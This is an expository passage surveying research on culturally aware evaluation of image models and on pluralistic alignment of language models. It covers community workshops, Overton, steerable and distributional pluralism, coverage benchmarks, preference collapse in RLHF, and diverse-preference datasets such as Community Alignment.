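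The study shows what these models could get wrong, but not how often, because each participant saw pictures for only four or five requests. Two years later, Qadri and colleagues ran longer workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to find out how people judge such pictures. Some judgements were about accuracy, such as whether the model had drawn Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower in the right shape. Others were about whether the parts of a picture belonged together. One participant saw a picture of people boating at a Sikh place of worship, where nobody would do so, though each object in it might have looked correct on its own.

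*Back to the Communities* (2025) sets out a procedure that other groups could repeat. Evaluators first write down who they are and which culture they belong to. They then agree on the wording of the request and note what they expect a good picture to include before generating any pictures. This order makes their assumptions explicit before the pictures can confirm or upset them, a purpose Gadamer would have recognised. The evaluators also compare ranges of pictures, which is essential for detecting stereotypes like the beards because no single picture can reveal them.

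### Describing sensitive photographs

A model can also misinterpret a picture that someone else made. In *Century*, Akbulut, Robinson and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 images from Wikipedia, mostly connected with conflict, oppression, discrimination or reform. They asked four models to describe the images and give historical context. They drew up criteria from museum and archive guidelines instead of writing one correct answer for each image. A good description had to be accurate, thorough and objective.

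Human raters assessed the models' descriptions of 63 of the images. They judged that GPT-4o correctly identified the image in 45.5% of its answers, and the other three models in between 12% and 24%. Some errors replaced a less famous history with a more famous one. One model mistook a photograph of two Rwandan activists with an American ambassador for one of African American leaders. The Syrian town of Hama after the 1982 massacre was misidentified as Hiroshima, and a map of Ethiopia as the Republic of Texas. These models were from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

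Some of the low scores are due to the test itself. For example, one image shows a present-day monastery because a battle once took place there, which nobody could work out from the picture alone. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend testing models both with and without accompanying information, which is close to what Kommers and colleagues mean by measuring context.

The objectivity criterion penalises loaded language, as many museums do, but a neutral caption is also a choice. Akbulut and colleagues concede that a persecuted community might reject it and want a caption that openly condemns what the picture shows. Their raters had research experience, and many had a degree in history, but the researchers did not recruit them from the communities in the pictures. The researchers suggest that developers consult those communities and then adjust the objectivity scores.

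### What makes a reading bad

Even if every interpretation depends on a point of view, Gemini's images of soldiers can still be wrong, because some images depict matters of fact. The Lotus Tower and the sex of the popes are other examples. Kommers and colleagues compare sorting a model's outputs into right and wrong with asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. That comparison suits a painting of family life, but it may mislead readers into thinking that nobody can call factual errors wrong.

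The hermeneutic circle also provides a test when the facts allow several readings. A reading is bad if it fails to account for some of the parts. Taking the soldier request to mean "draw some people in uniform", for example, ignores two of its words. Readers can also go wrong by keeping an assumption after the evidence contradicts it, as a model would if it kept drawing the same soldier after the teacher had explained what the lesson was about.

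These tests can detect misunderstanding but not malice. Members of a neo-Nazi forum might read every detail of a heroic portrait of the soldier correctly and think it entirely appropriate. Kommers and colleagues want evaluators to assess whether an output is appropriate within its own cultural framework, but they offer no way to judge the framework. Jürgen Habermas made a similar objection to Gadamer, arguing that traditions pass on domination as well as understanding. Gadamer replied that critics of a tradition also rely on one. That may be true, but a developer deciding whether to serve the forum still needs a moral standard from outside hermeneutics, such as Schuster and Kilov's test for reasonable disagreement.

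### Who speaks for a community

Participants in these studies often disagreed. In one of Qadri and colleagues' workshops, some Pakistanis worried that pictures of women in traditional clothes made the country look backward. Another participant answered that a model should represent the culture and not "a small minority of women". A third said that ambassadors would want flattering pictures, but the group wanted stray cats and electricity poles. A government office speaking for Pakistan would therefore have given a different answer from the participants.

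The choice of participants matters just as much. The 2023 study required English, and 17 of its 36 participants were academic researchers. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the group probably leaned towards the urban upper class. Without the Dalit academic, the group might have missed the problem with the pictures of Dalit life.

Anthropologists have faced the same difficulty. Vincent Crapanzano complained that Geertz attributed motives to "the Balinese" in general with little evidence from any particular Balinese person. Schmer-Galunder adds that anthropologists developed many of their most influential concepts in the service of colonial administrations, and imposed categories on people who had no part in making them. The quality of a thick description is limited by the describer's access to the people described, and its detail can make it look more authoritative than it is.

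In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) more modestly treat their participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives. They held workshops with 27 people: blind and partially sighted people in Britain, and current or former residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu in southern India. Each group discussed pictures of two objects that matter to it, such as a guide cane or a Keralan racing boat. Participants disagreed about the appropriateness of 33% of the pictures.

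The researchers then turned the discussions into checklists, leaving out any feature that participants strongly disputed. For example, participants disagreed about red reflective tape on a guide cane, so the checklist doesn't mention tape. This makes the checklist usable, but its consensus comes from leaving out the disputes. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the decision reflects a value judgement. For some disputes, varying the pictures in a set can work better than applying one rule to every picture. The participant who objected to all the traditional clothes suggested that one picture in four could show a woman from "a modern society", which would still have left room for traditional clothes.

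### From workshops to training

Developers train image models on far more judgements than any workshop can supply, but a model can apply a checklist to any number of pictures. Johnson and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, passing a picture only if it met every item on the list. Members of the research team labelled 300 new pictures by hand, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs for 78% to 88% of them, depending on the object.

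GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the pictures failed, so rejecting every picture would have matched the researchers' judgments at least as often as GPT-4o did on five of the six objects. The researchers found no acceptable picture of the racing boat, but GPT-4o passed 17% of them. It was reliable on simple features, agreeing with people 98% of the time about whether a cane was white, but it agreed only 39% of the time about whether braille dots formed a valid pattern. An image model trained on GPT-4o's ratings could therefore learn to make canes white while still producing invalid braille.

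GPT-4o was also a poor substitute for the workshops. When the researchers asked it to write a checklist for a braille notetaker, an electronic device that blind people use to write and read by touch, the checklist required a screen for "visual feedback". Its checklist for the Keralan saree overlapped much more with the community's. Developers may therefore need workshops most for the subjects that models describe least accurately, and can probably spend less effort on the rest.

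Some of what people know about their culture may never fit on a checklist. Qadri and colleagues' participants sometimes struggled to explain why a picture was wrong, and said things like "there's a vibe" instead. The checklists also describe objects, so an accurately drawn saree would pass even in a scene that repeated stereotypes about Indian poverty. Training a model to satisfy such a list could make the objects more accurate without changing the connotations.

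Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, go further and argue that cultural alignment exists only in individual interactions, because an output has to fit the cultural cues in a particular request. If they are right, no benchmark score could show that a model is culturally aligned for Kerala or Pakistan. Developers could still train a model by rewarding it for noticing cues, or for asking what a picture is for when the answer would change what it should draw.

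Finding a failure also takes far fewer judgements than training a model to avoid it. A few historians making ordinary requests before the launch would probably have discovered in an afternoon that Gemini misrepresented the Founding Fathers.

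## Three definitions of a pluralistic model

The workshop participant who wanted one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society" was asking for variety across a set of pictures. A chatbot can also put several views into one answer, or adopt whichever view a user asks for. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named and formally defined each of these behaviours in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, and many researchers have since adopted these names and definitions.

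### One question, three kinds of pluralism

Take the question "Should relatives tell you when you have put on weight?" Suppose that in some town 60% of people say relatives should keep quiet, 30% say they may comment if they mean it kindly, and 10% say they have a duty to speak up. (The numbers are invented.)

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers at once. In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Here, the window $W(x)$ for a question $x$ is the set of all reasonable answers to it, and the model $M$ meets the definition if its response contains exactly those answers:

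$$M(x)=W(x)$$

An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. If 10% is a significant swath, the model should explain all three of the town's views.

A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective on request. Given a question $x$ and a permitted attribute $a$, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, its response $M(x,a)$ must be consistent with $a$ or follow from it. A user preparing for a family visit could ask how someone who sees such comments as care would answer. The model would then defend the comments as care, without adding advice about boundaries.

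A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer $y$ as a chosen population $G$:

$$P_M(y\mid x)=P_G(y\mid x)$$

If the town asked this model the question a thousand times, about 600 of the answers would be "keep quiet" and about 100 would be "they have a duty."

A model can meet one definition and fail another. If it summarised all three views every time, it would be Overton-pluralistic but not distributionally pluralistic, since few people in the town would answer like that. A model that exactly matched the town's distribution of views would show each user a single view, and most users would never learn that anyone disagreed. A steerable model might defend any view on request but tell users who didn't request one that relatives should keep quiet. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to meet every definition. They recommend Overton pluralism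 for giving advice, steerability for customisation, and distributional pluralism for simulating survey respondents.

### Benchmarks with more than one objective

Most benchmarks rank models by a single number. The roadmap proposes three kinds that measure several objectives separately.

A multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One model ranks above another only if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A model that scores 9 and 5 therefore ranks above one that scores 8 and 5, but neither ranks above or below one that scores 5 and 9. Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist has the same pattern, which a single score cannot represent.

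A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can change its priorities on request. Each trade-off $f$ is a rule for combining the objectives, such as 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, and $M_f$ is the model after someone has steered it towards that rule. The total score is

$$\sum_{f} f(M_f)$$

A model that replied cautiously whatever the instructions would do well under this rule but badly under one with the weights reversed.

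Jury-pluralistic benchmarks build on Gordon and colleagues' jury learning. They estimate how each of $n$ jurors would score a reply, then combine the scores $j_i$ with an explicit formula, such as

$$w_\alpha=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n j_i^{\,1-\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ rises, low scores count for more, until only the unhappiest juror matters. Suppose three jurors give one reply scores of 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. At $\alpha=0$ the first reply wins by 6.3 to 5.7, but at $\alpha=2$ the second wins by 5.6 to 2.5. Developers have to state how much weight they give the unhappy juror when they choose $\alpha$, but the formula doesn't determine the right value. It also puts everyone's scores on one scale, which Sorensen, Moore and colleagues concede is incompatible with the view that some values are incommensurable.

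### What training after pretraining does to the answers

Pretraining pushes a model towards distributional pluralism. If 30% of the relevant documents answer a question one way, the model minimises its prediction errors by giving that answer a 30% probability. It learns to match people who write on the internet, whose views may differ from those of any country's citizens. Preference training has no such tendency, because it rewards whichever replies score highest.

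Sorensen, Moore and colleagues therefore suspected that later training reduces distributional pluralism. To test this, they took models from three families, Llama, Gemma and GPT-3, and compared versions from before and after it. They used opinion questions from GlobalOpinionQA and a personality questionnaire with 120 items, and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's. These are some of the results, with lower numbers meaning a closer match:

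| | US opinions, before | US opinions, after | Personality, before | Personality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Nearly all the models moved away from the human answers and concentrated their answers on fewer options. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, but it is unclear whether the two GPT-3 models were versions of the same system. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of preference training, because some of the later models had also been through supervised fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* found that supervised fine-tuning did the most to set models' stances.

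Newer models show the same pattern. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families on seven datasets. The ordinary chat versions matched the target distributions less well than the pretrained versions in 20 of 21 comparisons. They also gave less varied responses to requests with many valid answers. In 100 attempts at such a request, the Gemma chat model produced only about six different valid answers on average.

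Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret the loss of variety more favourably. In answers to open-ended questions, they found that most of the apparent loss occurred because later training removed irrelevant and unhelpful material and combined information that the pretrained model had spread over several answers into a single longer one. On this account, the models lost some distributional pluralism but gained some Overton pluralism.

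This may well be right about long answers, but it can't explain the survey results. A model that has to choose A, B or C can't summarise, so a user who asks for a one-word answer will probably get the same word as everyone else. Direct measurements of coverage show that long answers also leave out more than the comparison with pretrained models suggests.

### How much of the window models cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans about 60 contested questions. The participants wrote down their own views, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well eight models' responses represented them. The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar views. They counted a view as covered if the group that held it gave the response an average of at least 4 out of 5. The score for a question is the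 share of views covered:

$$\text{Coverage}(M,x)=\frac{\text{number of views in } W(x) \text{ that the response covers}}{\text{number of views in } W(x)}$$

On gun control, for example, the participants held six distinct views. A response that covered only the call for stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each view by its number of supporters would raise the score to about 0.66.

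After adjusting for differences between the questions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the average only to 0.69, still leaving out nearly a third of the views. With weighting, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical response that satisfied only the largest group on each question. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

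Covering more views is different from seeming neutral. Across seven models and 15 political questions, the models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted to the people who rated them in an earlier study. The correlation was −0.41, which is weak evidence with only seven models, but the pattern makes sense because a bland, centrist answer can avoid offending anyone and still leave most people feeling that it ignored their view.

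A model could also raise its coverage by listing every opinion it can generate. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work published up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) therefore want researchers to report validity too, meaning the share of listed views that people hold or consider defensible. If people support six views and a model lists eight, including four of those six, its coverage is 0.67 but its validity is 0.5.

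Coverage can also depend on what users reveal about themselves. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compares models' answers with claims from real online discussions and finds that models cover fewer of those claims once the user has stated a belief. Someone who asks "my aunt was rude to me, wasn't she?" may therefore get fewer views than someone who asks neutrally, despite probably needing them more.

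### Training a model to match a population

If later training narrows the range of a model's answers, a different kind of training might widen it again. In Spectrum Tuning, each training example describes a source, such as one person's survey answers or poems in a particular form, and then lists many items from it in random order. The model learns to predict the items but not the description. The random order makes the next item uncertain, so the model does best by giving every possible item the right probability.

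The researchers gathered tasks from more than 40 collections, trained the models on some of the collections and tested them on the rest. On the seven datasets, the tuned models matched the target distributions better than the pretrained models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. They also put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, while the pretrained models put about half. For Gemma, the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts rose to about 40. However, the tuned models were generally worse than ordinary chat models on tests of general ability.

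Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, examined whether such training carries over to new questions. Jo trained a small Llama 3.2 model on about 70% of 1,506 American opinion questions, using the percentage of people who chose each answer, and measured how far the model's answers would have to shift along the response scale to match people's. This distance averaged 0.22 before training and 0.13 on unseen questions afterwards. Flattening the original model's probabilities by the same amount on every question reduced it to 0.17. About half of the improvement may therefore come from spreading the answers more evenly, and the rest from learning what Americans think.

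Training on one topic nearly always helped with others, especially related ones. Training on questions about COVID-19, for instance, improved the model's answers about trust in institutions. Open-ended answers were harder. After training on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, the model still matched none of the people's answers on about 20% of new questions, down from 30%.

The training also had side effects. The model trained on opinion questions did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The one trained on *Family Feud* did better on it, but when asked for a joke, it consistently stopped before the punchline. Jo used only one very small model, so larger ones may behave differently, but the results suggest that developers should check more than how well a model matches the target distribution.

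### Steering by named values

Matching answers does not reveal the reasons behind them, so some researchers have models identify the relevant values first.

Much of this work goes back to *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 situations. People had typed these situations into an online demonstration of an earlier moral-judgement model. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries, each with an explanation and a label for whether the value, right or duty supports the action, opposes it or could do either. For example, honesty opposes telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being supports it.

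The team then trained a model, Kaleido, to produce such entries itself. For a new situation, it generates 100 candidates, scores their relevance, and drops irrelevant and repetitive ones. It can also combine the rest into a verdict on an action $a$:

$$V(a)=\sum_{v} R(v\mid a)\,V(v\mid a)$$

$R$ is the relevance of the consideration $v$, and $V(v\mid a)$ is how far it supports or opposes the action. Users can see how much each consideration contributed and set the weight of any they reject to zero. The sum still reduces several values to one number, which many pluralists object to, but the researchers present the verdict as an extension, not as Kaleido's main purpose.

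People preferred the lists from the largest version of Kaleido to GPT-4's 58% of the time. The evidence about whose values the lists contain is weaker. Kaleido's relevance scores correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who considered a value relevant, probably because the model had learned what GPT-4 would list. The researchers also showed ValuePrism entries to 613 Americans from varied backgrounds and found no significant differences between groups' responses. But they recruited nobody outside the United States, and people who accept a list of values might have written a different one themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

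Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, store values inside a language model instead of in a dataset. Their pool has 31, including benevolence, tradition, utilitarianism, karma and face (one's standing in the eyes of others). For each value, they collect pairs of texts that take opposite stances on it, and find a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that separates the two. When the model writes, VISPA adds some of that direction to its activity $h$:

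$$\hat h=h+\lambda v$$

A small classifier sets the strength $\lambda$ for each input. Another program scores all 31 values for relevance to the user's question and picks the top six. The steered model writes a separate comment for each value, because steering it towards conflicting values at once makes the output unstable. A second model then summarises the comments for an Overton answer, uses the most relevant comment for a steered answer, or combines their probabilities to estimate a population's answers.

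On a set of healthcare dilemmas, VISPA raised Llama 2 7B's coverage of the listed values from 20.8% to 35.9%. The best earlier method, which has a model play different personas, reached 23.1%, but that method did better than VISPA with two Qwen models. VISPA often estimated how people answer surveys more accurately than earlier methods did. Its steered answers were usually competitive but not always the best.

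Choosing the right values mattered less for coverage than for matching survey answers. Six random values gave Llama 2 7B a coverage of 34.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from writing several comments under different influences. For survey answers, selection cut the distance from 0.28 to 0.18. Selection can still be rough. In one of Zheng and colleagues' own examples, destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, the reference list contains the protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. VISPA's top choices include benevolence, justice and achievement, but nothing about property or the environment.

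These coverage figures are not comparable with Poole-Dayan and colleagues' scores. A program checks VISPA's responses against lists of values from ValuePrism, so a high score means the response mentions the values GPT-4 listed as relevant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked the people who held each view whether they felt represented.

### Whose judgements count

Each definition of pluralism specifies how a model should handle disagreement, but not whose. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as a separate question. Researchers can compare a model with a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as older women, and success with one doesn't guarantee success with another.

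Suppose a town has equal numbers of older and younger residents, and 80% of the older residents but only 20% of the younger ones approve of relatives commenting on weight. A model that reverses the two figures still correctly predicts that half the town approves, so a developer who checked only the total would miss the error. Using smaller groups can expose such errors, but each group then has fewer people. An estimate for older religious women, for example, may rest on so few respondents that the apparent difference is due to chance.

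The survey found 29 papers that specified both a kind of pluralism and a human reference group. Some covered several combinations, giving 38 entries in total: 18 on distributional pluralism, 16 on steerable pluralism and four on Overton pluralism. All four Overton entries used a whole population as the reference group. None of the papers examined which answers a particular country or community considers reasonable. A range of reasonable answers drawn from American opinion could easily leave out a view that is ordinary among Chinese immigrants in Melbourne. Wu and Bodhwani propose asking each of several well-sampled groups which views it finds defensible on the same contested question.

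### Reasonable views, prejudices and caricatures

Such a study would still need a rule for deciding which views belong in the window. Under the roadmap's definition, an answer is reasonable if "significant swaths" of people agree with it, so popular contempt for fat people would count as reasonable. An answer even counts as correct if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds accept it. Developers may add restrictions, for instance for safety, but then the moral judgment lies in those restrictions rather than in the definition. Schuster and Kilov's test would exclude contempt however popular it was.

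A window that is too wide creates false balance. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues tested for this by writing ten plainly bad actions and ten plainly good ones, and Kaleido produced no considerations in favour of the bad ones or against the good ones. This result is reassuring about extreme cases, but the difficult cases are in between. The roadmap suggests stating how much support each answer has. The user with the outspoken aunt could then learn that some people see a duty to comment on weight without concluding that most do.

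Distributional pluralism has a more direct problem with prejudice. If 10% of a population thinks fat people are lazy, a model that matches that population exactly will express that view in 10% of its answers on the subject. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, but the model then no longer matches the population. Wu and Bodhwani's distinction between describing opinions and deciding how to act on them is more useful. A pollster needs to count the 10% in a forecast, but an employer's screening software should never act on their view. This is the separation view again, and it makes distributional pluralism a good standard for some uses and a bad one for others.

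Steerable pluralism can turn people into caricatures, as when Durmus and colleagues' model greatly exaggerated how many Russians disapprove of sex between unmarried adults. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring whether a request to answer as a member of group $g$ brings the model closer to the group's real answers:

$$\text{gain}=D(Q,H)-D(Q_g,H)$$

$Q$ is the model's usual distribution of answers, $Q_g$ its distribution after the request, $H$ the group's own distribution, and $D$ the distance between two distributions. Suppose 40% of a group approve of comments on weight. A model approves 20% of the time by default and 90% of the time when asked to answer as a member of the group. If $D$ is the gap in percentage points, the gain is 20 − 50, or −30. The request moved the model's answers in the right direction but too far, making them less accurate. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions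 on which groups barely differ, because large differences in a model's answers to those questions would be false.

Developers can reduce caricature by steering a model with a person's own judgements instead of a group label. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) reports that short written descriptions of the values behind someone's past judgements kept over 70% of the information useful for predicting new ones. Grouping people by these descriptions also predicted their judgements far better than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups. But a chatbot has no past judgements from a new user, and the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat model can make it worse at using the ones it gets. On tasks such as predicting a person's next answer from earlier ones, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues found that chat models were significantly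 less accurate than pretrained models in 35 of 76 comparisons, and more accurate in only seven.

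## The Community Alignment dataset: training on preferences that differ

Standard preference training pools everyone's judgements, but a chatbot can learn from a person's own judgements only if training keeps them separate. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." The chatbot could reply that healing takes time (A) or offer comfort from the user's faith (B). Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) use similar replies in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to show how two groups of users can want different things. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B (the figures are invented), standard training can produce a model that gives A about 98% of the time.

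### How 60% becomes 98%

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, and only the gap between the scores affects that probability. If 60% of raters chose A, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the best-fitting gap is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41.

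The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared set of scores, so the reward model can't distinguish people who are unsure from people who disagree with each other. A hundred unsure people who each pick reply A six times out of ten produce the same gap in scores as 60 people who always pick A and 40 who always pick B.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty discourages it from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. If $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the aim is

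$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. At the optimum, the score of a reply $y$ equals $\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, apart from a constant that is the same for every reply. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives this relation for direct preference optimisation. Subtracting B's score from A's gives

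$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

If the starting model gave both replies equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of A are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is preference training with a reward model. With no penalty, the trained model would always give the response that a 51% majority preferred. A penalty weight of 1 would keep A at 60% here, but only because the starting odds were equal. If the starting model had favoured A by nine to one, the trained model would give A 93% of the time. Xiao and colleagues stress that the skew appears even when the reward model's scores describe the raters perfectly.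 Developers can reduce the skew by stopping training early, but the training target is still wrong.

### Small preferences and urgent needs

Pooled comparisons also hide how much each reply matters to people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly improves the advice for most users but badly harms those who can't afford college without a grant.

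The same could be true of the replies about loss. Suppose each of the 60% gains one unit of comfort from getting A instead of B, and each of the 40% gains five units from getting B. Per hundred users, A then provides 60 units and B 200, but the comparisons still favour A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average benefit using only comparisons, however many it has. The standard method instead ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by how often they beat the others on average. Under this rule, raters can sometimes gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

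Intense preferences may not always deserve more weight, and the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who wants to account for intensity needs other evidence, such as ratings on a scale or raters' own explanations.

### When every candidate says much the same

Raters can express a preference only for the kinds of reply they are shown. Community Alignment's predecessor was PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. The participants described their values, then talked to 21 models about topics of their own choosing and rated the replies on a scale from 1 to 100. Each rating links to a profile of the person who gave it. Americans rated the most popular model highest only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others picked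 at random.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, suspected that such data still missed common preferences because the candidate replies were too alike. They first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help talking to one's mother. For most requests, the researchers chose three replies that differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as equality and participation.

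People's choices varied widely within every country, but the 21 models tested, answering the same requests in English, nearly always leaned towards the secular and self-expressive ends of the two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. They calculated this by averaging each person's choices on both dimensions and counting the people who were at least as secular and as self-expressive as the lowest-scoring models.

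The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' replies. Participants also had a fourth option, an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The researchers excluded it from the main analysis because it usually duplicated the secular or self-expressive option, which gave that side two chances to be chosen. That is a fair reason, but many people evidently liked the default reply, perhaps because it was clearer or more useful.

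In the survey, the five countries looked much alike on these everyday requests, even though the two dimensions are known for separating countries. The variation was among people within each country. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because few of the requests were political. Asking where to go on holiday doesn't bring out the same differences as asking whether divorce is justifiable.

Developers usually obtain candidate replies by asking a model the same question several times. On average, a set of four such replies included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. The researchers instead asked for all four replies at once and said they should "represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional replies and 53% for survival-oriented ones, so the models could write the replies they usually left out.

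To test whether this affects training, the team used PRISM's requests and had GPT-4o simulate a rater who always picks the reply closer to a given value. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these choices with direct preference optimisation and compared it with its original version. After training on ordinary candidates, the model gave the more traditional reply in only 50% to 53% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. After training on varied candidates from a single model, it did so in 82%. The simulated rater's preference was the same throughout, so the candidates caused the difference. The test covers only these two dimensions of value, and real raters are less consistent.

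Community Alignment applies the same technique to human raters. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first round of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately varied replies and one default reply. At least ten people rated the same replies for 2,582 of the requests, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. The typical rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so it is easier to learn what one person likes.

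The raters are less varied than the list of countries suggests. All of them needed some English to read the instructions, and as a group they were more educated than the populations of their countries. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. The team also avoided politics, mental health and human rights in the requests it wrote in advance, though raters could bring up such subjects themselves.

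### Choosing raters and combining their answers

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters affects the finished model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated replies that a model without safety filtering gave to requests about gender. People who rated the same reply disagreed in 85% of cases. They estimated that men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

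The team then trained seven small and medium-sized models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were about 0.05 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and for models trained on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'. GPT-4o mini assigned all these scores, so the emotional awareness scores measure closeness to one model's idea of that quality. They do not show that Black participants' ratings produced a less perceptive chatbot.

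How the ratings were combined mattered more than the raters' gender. The table shows how much toxicity fell, compared with no training, under five ways of handling disagreement.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

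Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer. But averaging the ratings (second row), which erases the disagreement about a reply, worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The gain may come mainly from counting every rater's answer, whereas a majority vote discards the minority's answers. The unanimous ratings probably did badly because so few replies had them.

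Training on five-point ratings also reduced toxicity by 22% more than training on the same ratings collapsed to two categories. Two categories don't record how strongly people felt, and neither did the comparisons about Pell Grants.

### Four remedies for the divided raters

Xiao and colleagues propose changing the penalty. Instead of penalising distance from the starting model, their method rewards variety in the model's own answers:

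$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)-\log\pi(y)]$$

The best model then gives each reply a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so A stays at exactly 60%. In tests on two older models, a version of this method reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

Matching the raters satisfies fewer users, because the model doesn't know who is asking. It gives A to 60% of the people who want A and B to 40% of the people who want B. This spreads the unwanted replies more evenly between the two groups, but only 52% of users get the reply they prefer, compared with 60% under the training that almost always gives A.

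Another remedy is to keep a spread of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues give each reply an average score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and estimate both from comparisons:

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

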